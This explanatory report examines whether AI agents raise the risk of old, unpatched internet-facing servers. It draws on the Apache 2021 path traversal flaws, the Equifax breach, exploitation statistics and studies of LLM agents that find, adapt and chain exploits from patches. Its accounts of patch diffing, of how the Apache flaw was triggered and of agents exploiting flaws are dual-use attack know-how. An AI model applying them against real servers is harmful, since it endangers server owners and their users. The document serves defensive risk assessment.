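# Does AI-driven vulnerability discovery change the risk of running old, unpatched internet-facing servers?

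## How does an unpatched server get broken into?

An internet-facing server is a computer that accepts connections from anyone on the public internet, for example to deliver web pages, pass on mail or store a company's files. Its programs contain mistakes, and a mistake that lets someone do what the server's owner did not allow is called a vulnerability, or flaw. Software makers fix flaws with patches, which are changes to the code that usually arrive in a new release. A server is unpatched if its owner has not installed them. Attackers were using automated tools to search the internet for unpatched servers long before language models existed. LLM agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop and act on the results of earlier steps, can now also do some of the skilled work of an attack. How much danger this adds depends on which parts of a break-in used to be hard.

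### From discovery to patch

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, assumes in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* that someone will eventually find a flaw in any project. *Phases of CVD*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such cases, divides the customary process that should follow into six phases. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the software's maker or to a coordinator. The recipient checks that the report is accurate. The maker develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The public then learns of the flaw and the remedy, and finally the owners of affected machines install the remedy. During this process the flaw gets a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2021-41773, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

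The first five phases happen once, for everybody. The sixth has to happen again on every affected server, and on some it never does.

Disclosure helps attackers too. They can learn from the maker's advisory which releases have the flaw and roughly what it allows. If the code is open, they can also compare the old and new versions to work out what the fix repaired. This patch comparison requires skill, but agents can now take it on. An attacker can use what they learn to build an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that makes use of the flaw. Once someone posts a working exploit that anyone can download and run, known as a public exploit, attackers no longer need to understand the flaw.

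A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix. An N-day, which some papers call a "one-day", is a flaw that has already been disclosed, usually with a patch available. The time to exploit is the interval between the disclosure or patch and the first known exploitation, though sources differ on which start and end points they use. A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is a flaw with evidence of real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the security company VulnCheck keep separate lists of KEVs.

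A flaw can also be fixed in the source code months before ordinary users get a release they can install. In December 2025, two researchers reported a memory error in the Apache HTTP Server, a widely used open-source web server. The error might let an outsider run code. Apache says it fixed the source code on 11 December 2025 and released the fix on 4 May 2026, almost five months later.

### Patches not applied and patches that never come

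The term "unpatched server" covers two different kinds of machine. The first runs software that its maker still supports. A fix exists and the owner could install it today, but hasn't, perhaps because nobody remembers the machine or because an upgrade might break something.

The other runs end-of-support software, for which the maker no longer issues security fixes. One example is Apache's 2.2 series, which first appeared in December 2005. Apache published its last release, 2.2.34, in July 2017 and said some separate patches might follow until the end of that year. Sources therefore disagree on when support ended, with endoflife.date's *Apache HTTP Server* giving July and Apache itself giving December. A flaw that became public that September was fixed in a regular release of the newer 2.4 series within three weeks. Apache made no new release for 2.2, which its table of fixed versions records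 as "2.2.35-never", but it offered a source-code patch that owners could apply by hand.

When support for software ends, its users can lose information about new flaws as well as patches. Apache warns that flaws found after the end of support "may have affected 2.2 but will not be investigated or listed here". Its list of flaws in version 2.2 therefore stops in 2017. The lack of later entries is not evidence that the software is secure, because Apache has not been checking whether newer flaws affect it.

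### How reading a file becomes running a program

The kind of access a flaw gives matters as much as whether a patch exists. Remote code execution (RCE) is close to the worst case because it lets an outsider run programs of their choice on the server. They can then copy its data, install their own software or use the server to attack other machines.

Path traversal lets a request reach files outside the folders a web server is meant to share. A request names the file it wants by its path through the folders, and a path can include steps that mean "go up to the parent folder". If the server's checks let enough of those steps through, the request can leave the shared folder and reach files that were never meant to be public. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this in *CWE-22* as the improper limitation of a pathname to a restricted directory.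 The mistake is old and common, and GCVE's *CWE-22* links 15,947 entries in a public database to it, though several entries may describe the same flaw.

An attacker who has tricked a server into reaching its files can get further in two ways. The files may contain something the attacker can use, such as a password in a script's source code. If the next step relies on a second flaw, the attack is an exploit chain, which uses two or more flaws in sequence to achieve what none allows alone. The second way is more direct and works if the server runs the file as a program.

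### The Apache flaw of October 2021

CVE-2021-41773 made both outcomes possible. The flaw came from a July 2021 change, when Apache's developers replaced the function that cleans up the paths in incoming requests with a more efficient one, according to *CVE-2021-41773* by Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. They released the new code in version 2.4.49 in mid-September. On 29 September, Ash Daulton, an engineer at the hosting-software company cPanel, reported that it allowed path traversal. Apache released 2.4.50 with a fix on 4 October.

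The developer Stefan Eissing announced the flaw the next morning in *CVE-2021-41773* (Eissing, 2021), describing it as a way to read files outside the shared folders and warning that attackers were already using it. It is unclear from the dates whether those attacks began before the release, which would make the flaw a zero-day, or within about a day after it. In either case, attacks had begun before an owner who waited for the weekend installed the update.

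What had gone wrong was a matter of spelling. Web addresses may contain characters in a coded form, so one path can have many spellings, and a server has to decode a request before it can judge where the path leads. The new function failed to recognise the "go up" step in one of its coded spellings. Even so, three things had to line up before a request could reach a private file, as Eissing (2021), in *Apache httpd 2.4.50 post mortem*, explained:

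- The server had to run version 2.4.49.
- The request had to go through a folder that the owner had mapped into the website from elsewhere on the disk. For ordinary folders a further check caught the bad path.
- The owner had to have removed a default rule that denies access to the whole file system apart from the folders meant for the web. Most of the Linux distributions that the Apache team looked at install the server with that rule in place.

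To run code, an attacker also needed the server to have CGI (Common Gateway Interface) switched on. CGI is an old mechanism that lets a web server hand a request to a program and send back the program's output. The owner marks certain folders as holding these programs. If the requested path climbed out of a marked folder, the server would run the file it led to. That file could be the system's own command interpreter, which will start any other program the attacker names. CERT-EU's *Vulnerabilities in Apache HTTP Server*, from the EU institutions' security team, lists the same two conditions for code execution: CGI switched on and the protective default missing.

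There was a small dispute over whether to call this a code-execution flaw at all. A reader of a security mailing list objected that Apache's description of CVE-2021-41773 still mentioned only file disclosure. Yann (2021), replying for the developers' side in *Re: CVE-2021-42013*, said that anyone who ships such a dangerous custom configuration should get their own CVE. That seems harsh on owners, who could not have known in advance that one deleted rule was the only safeguard behind a faulty check. But the underlying point applies well beyond Apache. A version number shows that a server contains the faulty code, but it is little help in judging whether anyone can reach that code.

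### Why the first fix failed

Version 2.4.50 blocked the spelling in Daulton's report, but within two days other people had read the new code and found another way through. The server still accepted a certain malformed code that the first round of decoding turned into another code instead of a plain character. The safety checks ran at that point and let the path through. The server then decoded the path again while working out which file it referred to, and the "go up" step appeared after the checks had already passed. Apache gave this flaw its own identifier, CVE-2021-42013. Eissing (2021) acknowledged in *CVE-2021-42013* that the first fix was insufficient and that code execution was possible where CGI was enabled. Version 2.4.51, released on 7 October, rejects the malformed code and no longer decodes the same characters twice.

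Eissing thought the team might have found the second problem itself with more time, but it was under pressure to release 2.4.50. The team then shipped 2.4.51 after a shortened vote because, he wrote, "we feared this would not stay unknown for long". CISA's *Apache Releases Security Update for Apache HTTP Server* (2021) recommended 2.4.50 on 6 October and needed an update the following day. Owners who had already followed that advice had to upgrade again. Apache recommended no workaround for those who could not upgrade, but CERT-EU suggested that a filter in front of the server might help. Such a filter is a compensating control, which lowers the risk of a flaw without fixing it.

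Incomplete fixes are not rare. Apache found that its patch for a 2023 response-splitting flaw, issued in version 2.4.59, had not addressed the problem. It released a working fix in version 2.4.64, in July 2025. In July 2024, one release introduced a regression that the next release only partly fixed and the one after that fixed fully.

### Older is not always worse

CVE-2021-41773 affected only one release, and its successor affected two. A server left untouched since the summer of 2021 had neither flaw, while one updated to 2.4.49 in September was exposed. Staying on 2.4.48 was also unsafe, because 2.4.49 had fixed five other flaws. One of them, CVE-2021-40438, let an outsider make the server forward a request to a machine of the outsider's choosing.

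In November 2026, Apache fixed a critical flaw in its HTTP Server, CVE-2026-119618, that Anthropic's scanner for open-source software and two Google researchers had each reported. Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Apache Patches Critical HTTP Server RCE Found by Anthropic, Google* that the flaw could let attackers run code without logging in, on servers with the newer HTTP/2 protocol enabled. It affects versions 2.4.55 to 2.4.70. Version 2.4.55 dates from January 2023, so servers running earlier versions do not have the flaw.

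New code brings new flaws, but most old code stays in place, and so do its flaws. Of the 20 flaws that Apache fixed in version 2.4.69 on 1 October 2026, 14 go back to version 2.4.0, the start of a series first released to the public in February 2012. Apache rated all 20 low or moderate, and many need an unusual configuration, but they had been in running servers for up to 14 years before anyone reported them.

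### Three classes of flaw

For an attacker, flaws differ in practice by how much work remains to exploit them, and a public exploit leaves hardly any. Rapid7, a security company, notes that public exploits are available for CVE-2021-41773, so anyone who can download one and find a server still running version 2.4.49 with the wrong configuration can attack it.

Other flaws are known but have no public exploit. The attacker has an advisory and usually a patch to study, but must write the exploit. When Apache fixed a memory error in its module for Lua scripts in December 2021, it knew of no exploit but thought someone might be able to write one. It reported that its own team had tried and failed to build an exploit for an earlier one-byte overflow. Some flaws in this group lack an exploit because nobody has taken the trouble to write one, and others because they may not be exploitable. Easier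 access to expertise raises the risk only from the first kind.

The last class consists of flaws not yet discovered, which an attacker has to find before writing an exploit. However, a flaw can be in print for years without the software's maker knowing about it. A textbook on software security described a flaw in Apache's file-sharing module in October 2006, but nobody reported it to Apache's security team until August 2022, almost 16 years later. The fix came out in January 2023. Apache lists versions 2.4 to 2.4.54 as affected, but the book appeared more than five years before the first public 2.4 release, so older code must have had the flaw too.

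An old server usually has all three classes of flaw at once. Every flaw disclosed since its last update that affects its version is still open, and public exploits appear for some of these over the years. The server also has undiscovered flaws, many of them in code it shares with current releases. When someone discovers one of these, a maintained server gets a patch that fixes it. On an abandoned server, discovery only makes the flaw easier to exploit, because attackers can study the advisory and may later be able to download an exploit.

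## How great was the danger before language models?

An attacker does not need to know who owns a server, or even that it exists, before attacking it. IPv4, the internet's older and still widely used addressing system, has only about four billion addresses, and a scanning program can try them all. In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) scanned about 3.5 billion addresses in less than a day. They searched for copies of 18 popular applications that anyone could use without a login, and found 4,221. Anyone who connected to one could have run programs on it. More than half were still online and open four weeks later.

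This kind of scanning takes no judgement. A program sends the same request to every address and lists the machines whose replies show the targeted product or version. Another program can then try an exploit on each one. Each extra target takes almost no effort, so these programs treat a small company's forgotten server the same as a bank's.

### How soon an attack comes

Researchers use honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do, to measure how quickly attacks begin. The first contact usually comes within minutes or hours. Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) found that its decoy web server was first accessed within three minutes. A decoy at the University of Dhaka recorded its first attack in less than an hour, according to *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026), published by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the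 Asia-Pacific region.

A server can receive its first contact without being broken into, though. Search engines and researchers also scan the internet, and much hostile traffic has no effect. The decoy in Dhaka received 63,247 hits from 4,262 addresses, but only 14 led to attempts to download malware.

A better measure is how long a weak server lasts before someone gets in. Unit 42, the research group at the firewall vendor Palo Alto Networks, ran 320 decoy servers (honeypots) in July and August 2021 for *Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds*. Attackers got into 80% of them within 24 hours and all of them within a week. Decoys offering SSH, a common way to log in to a server remotely, lasted about three hours on average, database decoys eight and a half, Windows remote-desktop decoys eleven, and file-sharing decoys about 41. One attacker got into 96% of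 the 80 database decoys within 30 seconds.

The researchers also blocked known scanners on 48 of the honeypots, but this did not significantly change the number of attacks. Attackers changed addresses too often for blocking to help, and 85% of the addresses they used appeared on only one day.

Unit 42's experiment did not test its conclusion that owners cannot safely delay installing security fixes, though that conclusion may be right. The decoys had easily guessed passwords rather than unpatched flaws. An attacker can try the same few passwords on any machine with a login, while an exploit works only on machines with the flaw it targets.

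Karl and colleagues came closer to testing how attackers choose among products. They set up honeypots for their 18 applications, each of which a stranger could take over without a password or an exploit in the usual sense. In four weeks they recorded 2,195 attacks, and attackers took over seven of the applications, some within a few hours. Nobody took over the other eleven. It seems that attackers had not got round to adding them to an automated attack, or did not think it worth doing. So even before AI, an easy way in did not guarantee an attack within a month, because someone had to take an interest in the product first.

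### Two days at Equifax

In 2017, attackers took an interest in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications that is separate from the Apache HTTP Server. It had a flaw, CVE-2017-5638, that let an outsider run commands on the server. The best-known victim was Equifax, one of the three large US credit-reporting companies. Apache issued a patch in March 2017, two months before the theft of data began, as Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) recounts. A more detailed account is GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), in which the US Government Accountability Office relied on documents and interviews from Equifax. The main dates are these:

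- **8 March 2017:** The US government's computer emergency team published a notice about the flaw.
- **10 March:** Unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They got in with an exploit they had obtained from an unknown source, and confirmed that they could run commands. They took no data.
- **13 May:** Attackers began extracting personal data, in what GAO describes as a separate incident.
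- **29 July:** Equifax discovered the intrusion.
- **7 September:** Equifax told the public.

The company first estimated that the breach affected 143 million people in the United States. It raised the estimate to 145.5 million in October, and in March 2018 it identified another 2.4 million, some of whom it had already counted. Fortune gives a total of 148 million.

Equifax passed the warning on to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the dispute website never received it. A week after the disclosure, the company scanned its network for the flaw but missed it, and by then outsiders had already found it.

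The first entry came two days after the notice, so even a fairly prompt owner might have patched too late to prevent it. A patch in April could still have stopped the thieves in May if they needed the same flaw to get in. Other failings made the damage much worse. The attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to 48 further databases. A device meant to inspect network traffic had been letting encrypted traffic through unchecked because a certificate had expired. Signs of the intrusion appeared when an administrator replaced the certificate.

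The hard part of the work was already done for the first attackers, because they had a working exploit and could find targets by scanning.

### Old flaws stay in use

Attackers were still trying to use the Struts flaw eight years after the Equifax breach, according to GreyNoise's *A Blindspot in Cyber Defense* (2025). GreyNoise, a company that records and sells data on internet scanning, detected the attempts with its own sensors.

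GreyNoise looked at flaws published between 2010 and 2020 that attackers were known to have used on internet-facing systems. Attackers targeted some constantly, like the one in Struts. They targeted others frequently with occasional pauses, including a 2018 path traversal flaw in Fortinet's software for remote access to company networks. Attacks on a third group came in irregular bursts. Attacks on the least predictable flaws almost stopped for long periods and then briefly resumed. About two thirds of the flaws in this last group were in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls.

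A few quiet years are therefore weak evidence that an old server is safe. GreyNoise also found flaws from 2020 or earlier that first appeared on VulnCheck's KEV list, which includes all of CISA's, in 2024 or later. Some of that delay may be in the reporting, since a flaw is listed when someone reports an attack, and attackers may have been using it unnoticed for years. CISA also started its list only in 2021 and then added a large backlog.

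Of the flaws that GreyNoise saw attackers use in 2024, 40% dated from 2020 or earlier, and some from the 1990s, according to a company press release carried by CIO Influence. Censys' *On the Internet, Everything Old is Exploitable Again*, which discusses the same data, reports that attackers regularly targeted many flaws more than five years old. The data cover attempted attacks and don't show how many succeeded, since an attacker can send an exploit to every address even if most of the machines are immune. But it would be odd for so many people to keep trying if no vulnerable machines were left.

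### How many old servers there are

Many internet-facing servers still run software that is no longer supported. *The Last of the Apaches* (Arakas, Pallis and colleagues, 2026) used internet-wide scans from January 2026 to look for end-of-support versions of six widely used server products. It found at least one on more than 6 million of 44.3 million machines, or roughly one in seven.

| Software | Machines running an unsupported version | Share of all machines running that software |
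|---|---|---|
| Nginx (web server) | 3,563,956 | 17.28% |
| PHP (scripting language for websites) | 1,969,278 | 60.91% |
| Apache HTTP Server | 543,086 | 5.37% |
| MariaDB (database) | 202,402 | 17.05% |
| MySQL (database) | 31,000 | 1.30% |
| Squid (caching proxy) | 3,033 | 0.06% |

Unsupported software does not always have a serious known flaw. Of the Apache machines in the table, 523,301 run a version with at least one flaw rated critical, but only about 4.5% of the PHP machines run a version with a flaw rated high or critical.

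The researchers did not try to break into any of these machines, so their figures describe potential danger. They matched version numbers to lists of flaws, but some suppliers repair old software without changing its version number. Some of the machines may also be honeypots. Arakas and colleagues cite estimates of up to 15–25% for internet-facing servers in general. Other errors lowered the total, which the researchers think is too low. They counted every machine that hid its version number as up to date, and they left out several unsupported Nginx versions that a data source had missed.

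The number of old machines falls slowly, if at all. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the count for unsupported Apache dropped from about 666,000 to 446,000, but by January 2026 it had risen to 543,000. The researchers attribute such rises partly to newer versions losing support, but that cannot explain this one, because no Apache series has lost support since 2017. Changes in which machines the scans reached, or in which machines revealed their version, seem more likely. In January 2026, more than half a million machines were still running a version of Apache that had been unsupported for at least eight years.

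End-of-life copies of Microsoft's web server, IIS, add to the total. In 2026, Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners about vulnerable machines, counted more than 511,000 of them (*Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans*, 2026). More than 227,000 of them were too old even for Microsoft's extended security updates.

Supported products also go unpatched. In August 2026, more than 8,300 internet-facing copies of Gitea, a program for hosting source code, still lacked the fix for a critical flaw that attackers were already using. That count also comes from Shadowserver, through a Bleeping Computer story listed in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*.

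### How many flaws attackers used

An old server may have dozens of known flaws, but attackers have never used most published flaws. The best historical figures come from the researchers behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) combined records from four organisations whose sensors detect attempted attacks. Of the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022, the sensors had detected attempts against 12,243 (6.4%) since July 2016.

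The share of flaws that are exploited depends a good deal on the period and on what counts as exploitation. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) followed flaws for one year after publication and found that 3.7% were exploited. CISA's KEV list, which has stricter criteria, had only 866 entries when the researchers collected their data for the 2023 paper, less than half a percent of all published flaws. The longer period is more relevant for an old server because the server's flaws stay open after the first year.

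A server can be at high risk even if each of its flaws is unlikely to be exploited. Suppose a server has 20 unpatched flaws, and each has a 5% chance of being exploited somewhere. If these chances were independent, the probability that attackers would exploit at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure would differ, because flaws in the same product are not independent and an attack somewhere on the internet need not reach this server. The example still shows why a server's age matters so much, since unpatched flaws accumulate over time.

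All these rates probably miss some attacks. The sensors mostly detect an attack by its signature, a known pattern in the traffic, so they usually can't count attacks that no one has described yet. Jacobs and colleagues point out that for common types of web flaw, including path traversal, security companies rarely write a signature for each individual flaw. One signature covers the whole type, so the sensors may detect an attack without linking it to a particular CVE.

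### What a public exploit changed

In the 2019 study, attackers used 16.5% of the flaws with published exploit code within a year of disclosure. The share was 37.1% for flaws with an exploit built into a ready-made attack toolkit. The paper does not give a rate for flaws with neither, but its other figures imply about 2%.

A larger data set shows a similar pattern. *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) examined about 76,000 flaws from 2009 to 2018. Attackers had exploited roughly 2,100 (22%) of the about 9,700 flaws with published exploit code, and about 2,100 (3%) of the 66,000 without it. Flaws with published code were therefore about seven times as likely to be exploited.

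Some of this difference must have causes other than publication. People write exploits for useful-looking flaws in widely used products, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Sometimes researchers publish an exploit because attacks have already begun. The 2019 paper partly deals with this by comparing flaws that are alike in vendor, type and number of published references. The odds of exploitation were still about 4.5 times as high for flaws with public exploit code, and about 7.4 times as high for flaws included in a toolkit. Statistical adjustment cannot account for everything that makes a flaw attractive, so the true effect of publication could well be smaller.

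How easy an exploit is to use seems to matter more than whether it is public. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) gives early evidence from exploit kits, which criminals sold to each other for attacking visitors to websites. About 76% of the flaws in these kits appeared in records of real attacks. A flaw's presence in a large public database of exploits was a much weaker sign that attackers had used it. The kits attacked people's own computers, so the percentage does not apply to servers. The explanation probably does apply: much published code is only a demonstration that needs more work, while a buyer can use a kit without special skill.

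### Where attackers' limits gave protection

Attackers' lack of skill probably did little to protect an old server from flaws with a public exploit. If the exploit was reliable and the product common, automated attacks were likely to arrive and continue for years. Whether they worked depended on the server's configuration and any defenses in front of it. AI can add only a limited amount to this danger, because scanning already took little effort and the exploit was already written.

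Most known flaws had no public exploit. In the data for the 2023 EPSS paper, about 168,000 of the 192,035 published flaws had no exploit code in the three public collections that the researchers checked. Each was much less likely to be used than a flaw with a public exploit, but there were so many that they made up half of all the flaws attackers used between 2009 and 2018. Some attackers could evidently write their own exploits or buy them privately, but they didn't have time to do so for every flaw, which protected owners who had not patched.

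It is hard to say how much of the protection came from the shortage of skilled labor and how much from the flaws themselves. If labor was the main obstacle, making exploits easier to write could move many flaws from the 3% group towards the 22% group. But some flaws cannot be exploited, and others affect products that hardly anyone runs or give an attacker nothing of value. Easier exploit writing would add little to the risk from these.

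Attackers had to work hardest to exploit flaws that nobody had yet discovered, and few cases were known. Jacobs and colleagues counted 162 flaws in a public list of detected zero-day exploits kept by Google's Project Zero, which searches for such flaws, compared with more than 12,000 in their own records of exploitation. The list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and sensors that rely on known signatures are poor at detecting new ones. Even so, it seems unlikely that many attackers spent months looking for a new flaw to break into an ordinary old server, since a published one would usually work.

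## What can a language-model agent do that a scanner cannot?

A vulnerability scanner runs prewritten checks and lists the servers whose replies match known patterns. An LLM agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that an agent can run a scanner as one of these steps, so it can do whatever a scanner does and then act on the results.

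A scanner can miss many flaws if it has no checks for them. CVE-Bench is a test set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, each with a running copy of the vulnerable software. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZAP, a free general-purpose scanner, identified none of them with all its options switched on. The paper's own agents, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, exploited 12. The agents had an advantage, because they were given the source code and a pointer to each flaw. Without that help they exploited four. A scanner with a check for a particular CVE would also have done better than ZAP, but someone has to write the check first.

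### Finding servers and identifying their software

Agents add least to what scanners can do at the start of an attack. Scanning programs could already try every IPv4 address in less than a day, and using a language model for each address would only make that slower and more expensive. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten security professionals and several agents looked for flaws in the same university network of about 8,000 machines. All the professionals began with ordinary scanners, and the researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, followed much the same routine.

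The difference came after the scan, when ARTEMIS started another agent in the background to investigate each result that looked interesting. At one point it had eight running at once. By contrast, one of the professionals noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it. The language model alone doesn't make an agent this persistent. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the same model as one version of ARTEMIS, stopped in under 20 minutes and reported mostly what a scanner would have found. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours because its designers built it to take notes, summarise its progress and resume.

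The next step is to identify the server's software. Scanners often rely on the name and version number in the server's replies, which the owner may have hidden. An agent can also consider indirect clues, such as the wording of an error page or a feature introduced in a certain release. Its answer is still a guess, and if a vendor has patched old software without changing the version number, the patch may not be visible from outside.

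The university network had an old Dell management controller, a small computer for administering a server remotely. Its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load its page. Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in a newer controller, but none of them found the same flaw in the old one, because they gave up when their browsers failed. ARTEMIS connected using text commands instead of a browser and exploited the flaw. A person could have done the same with a different tool, so the controller's age did not make it any safer.

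The lack of a browser was a handicap for ARTEMIS elsewhere. Eight of the professionals found a way to run code on a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported some lesser problems and moved on. Lin and colleagues expect agents that can operate graphical interfaces to overcome much of this weakness.

### What attackers can learn from a patch

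Once attackers know which release a server runs, they need to know what flaws it has. A scanner can't work this out from an advisory or a patch, but a person can. The patch is usually the better source because it has to change the faulty code, while an advisory may describe the flaw in one vague sentence. An attacker who compares the code before and after the patch can concentrate on the few lines that changed.

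A patch protects only the servers whose owners install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw that remains on the others. They can study the fix as soon as it appears in public source code, which may be before ordinary users can install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, reports a median wait of 19 days for the Firefox fixes it covered, and Firefox is quick by industry standards.

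A patch for a current release may also reveal a flaw in an older release that no longer gets fixes, if both contain the same faulty code. The maker may never say that the older release is affected, as with Apache's 2.2 series. But anyone can compare the two versions and look for the same mistake, and an agent could do this tedious work for many patches.

Researchers had partly automated patch comparison long before language models. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, took a faulty program P and its patched version P′ and looked for an input x that broke a safety rule in the first but not in the second. If φ is the rule, the input must satisfy two conditions:

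φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

For example, a program might receive a number, add a little to it and reserve that much memory. Computers store such numbers in a fixed space, so if the number is close to the maximum, the sum wraps around to almost zero and the program reserves far too little. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the original number. Any input that fails this check is therefore likely to be dangerous to the unpatched program. One method located the new checks in patched programs, calculated which inputs would fail them and tried those inputs on the old versions. It succeeded on five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes.

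*Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by the security firm Errata Security, called Brumley and colleagues' paper overstated. It said that attackers had already been studying patches by hand for some time, and that the method automated, in certain cases, only one of the many steps needed for a fully working exploit. The criticism seems fair, because Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke the safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. Their method also required a patch that added a check, and many patches fix flaws in other ways.

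Language models depend less on the form of the patch. They can read the changed code together with the code around it, make a guess about what the developers were trying to prevent, and test that guess. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent triggered 56 of the flaws on the first run, at an average cost of about $4 per attempt. It did much better than the best earlier automated method, which generates large numbers of inputs aimed at the changed code.

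Agents can also misunderstand what a flaw allows, as happened in 15 of the 25 failures that Sajadi and colleagues examined among their agents. In some of these cases, the agent trusted a label too much, for instance taking "path traversal" to mean only reading files when the flaw let an attacker create or delete them. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4o.

### From a crash to a working exploit

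Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. To take control, the attacker has to make the program do something useful to them instead of crashing, and get past the operating system's protections. Conventional attack toolkits don't help with a new flaw, since they contain only exploits that people have already written. Xiao and colleagues say that a shortage of experts held up writing exploits more than any other step. They cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 disclosed flaws took a month or more to exploit.

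Their own tests suggest that a model can be good at understanding patches and still poor at building working exploits. From 18 Firefox patches, Claude Opus 4.8 produced the right crash for 11 but a working exploit for only two. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced the right crash for 14 and a working exploit for eight. It finished its first exploit in just under an hour.

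Anthropic was testing its own models, and it tested them on a browser component rather than on servers. For many server flaws, writing the exploit was never much of a barrier. The 2021 Apache path traversal involved no memory errors, so anyone who knew which spelling of a path the server failed to recognise had most of the exploit. Agents' skill with memory errors matters more for flaws that an owner might have left unpatched because they looked too hard to exploit.

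Owners sometimes rely on the software maker's judgement of how hard a flaw is to exploit. In another of Anthropic's tests, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14, and it took full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Triggering a flaw is well short of exploiting it, so the 13 don't prove that most of the ratings were wrong. But a model can evidently exploit some flaws that Microsoft thought attackers were unlikely to use.

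### Making an exploit work on a live server

A ready-made exploit sends what its author wrote. If the target uses different folder names or lacks a feature the author expected, the exploit fails and an automated attack moves on to the next address. An agent can read the error, change its approach and try again. This increases the risk to servers that have the flaw but are set up unusually enough for standard attacks to fail.

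Most evidence that agents can do this comes from test copies, which are easier targets than live servers. In *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), agents exploited CVE-2021-41773, an Apache path traversal flaw that human practitioners had found difficult. But the flaw is harmless in Apache's usual configuration, so the test's builders must have chosen a configuration that exposed it. On the internet, an agent has to find out whether the server's owner did the same. It may also have to find the right machine. Several models could exploit another flaw when its server was the only target, but none could when the server was one of several.

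Logins and settings cause many of the agents' failures. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested agents on flaws in web software and found that they could run exploit code but fail to trigger the flaw, because the configuration was complex or they could not get past a login. In 11 of the 25 failures that Sajadi and colleagues examined, the agent lacked some precondition, such as the right kind of account. One flaw could be exploited only after the application's settings were changed. The application's replies indicated that the settings were blocking the attack, but the agent kept repeating the direct approach.

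An agent attacking a live server may be unable to tell whether it has succeeded. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server's replies carried the status code for success, but the server had sent it back to the login page. One of Sajadi and colleagues' agents sent a badly formed request, got no useful answer and wrongly concluded that a defence had blocked it. Their test software told the agents after each attempt whether the exploit had worked, which real servers don't do.

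The server may also be behind a web filter. Liu and colleagues put three widely used filters in front of vulnerable applications, and none of the seven models they tested got an attack through. The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. The filters were also up to date, whereas a neglected server may have an outdated filter or none at all.

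Finally, mistakes are a bigger problem for an attacker on a live target. The agent in Pu and colleagues' experiment could crash its test machine any number of times and restart it from a saved state. A live server may stay down after a crash, and its owner may investigate. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave similar reasons why its simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts.

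Attackers can reduce the risk of being noticed by practising on their own machines. If an old release is still available to download, they can install it, let an agent try exploits on that copy until one works, and only then attack the live server. They still have to guess how the live server is configured. The risk of being noticed is also a weak deterrent if the owner has forgotten that the server exists.

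### Combining flaws

A server may be open to an exploit chain even if no single flaw gives an outsider control. Suppose one flaw lets anyone read a configuration file, another lets a logged-in user upload a program, and a third lets a program with few rights take over the machine. Each looks limited when scored separately, because the first only reveals information, the second requires an account, and the third requires a foothold on the server. But if the configuration file contains a working password, an attacker can use the three in sequence to go from no access to full control.

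The usual severity scores rate one flaw at a time, so an owner who patches only high-scoring flaws could leave all three open. An ordinary scanner can list the three flaws, but it doesn't detect that exploiting one gives an attacker what the next requires.

Unpatched flaws accumulate on old servers, which gives attackers more flaws to chain together. Twenty flaws can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations will be useless, and checking them is so tedious that a human attacker would rarely do it for an ordinary server. An agent can discard most of them by reasoning about what each flaw requires and what it gives the attacker. Chains can also fail in more ways than single exploits, because every step has to work on the same server with the same settings. An attacker doesn't need a chain if the server already has a remote code execution flaw with a public exploit,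 so agents' ability to build chains matters most for servers whose remaining flaws all look minor.

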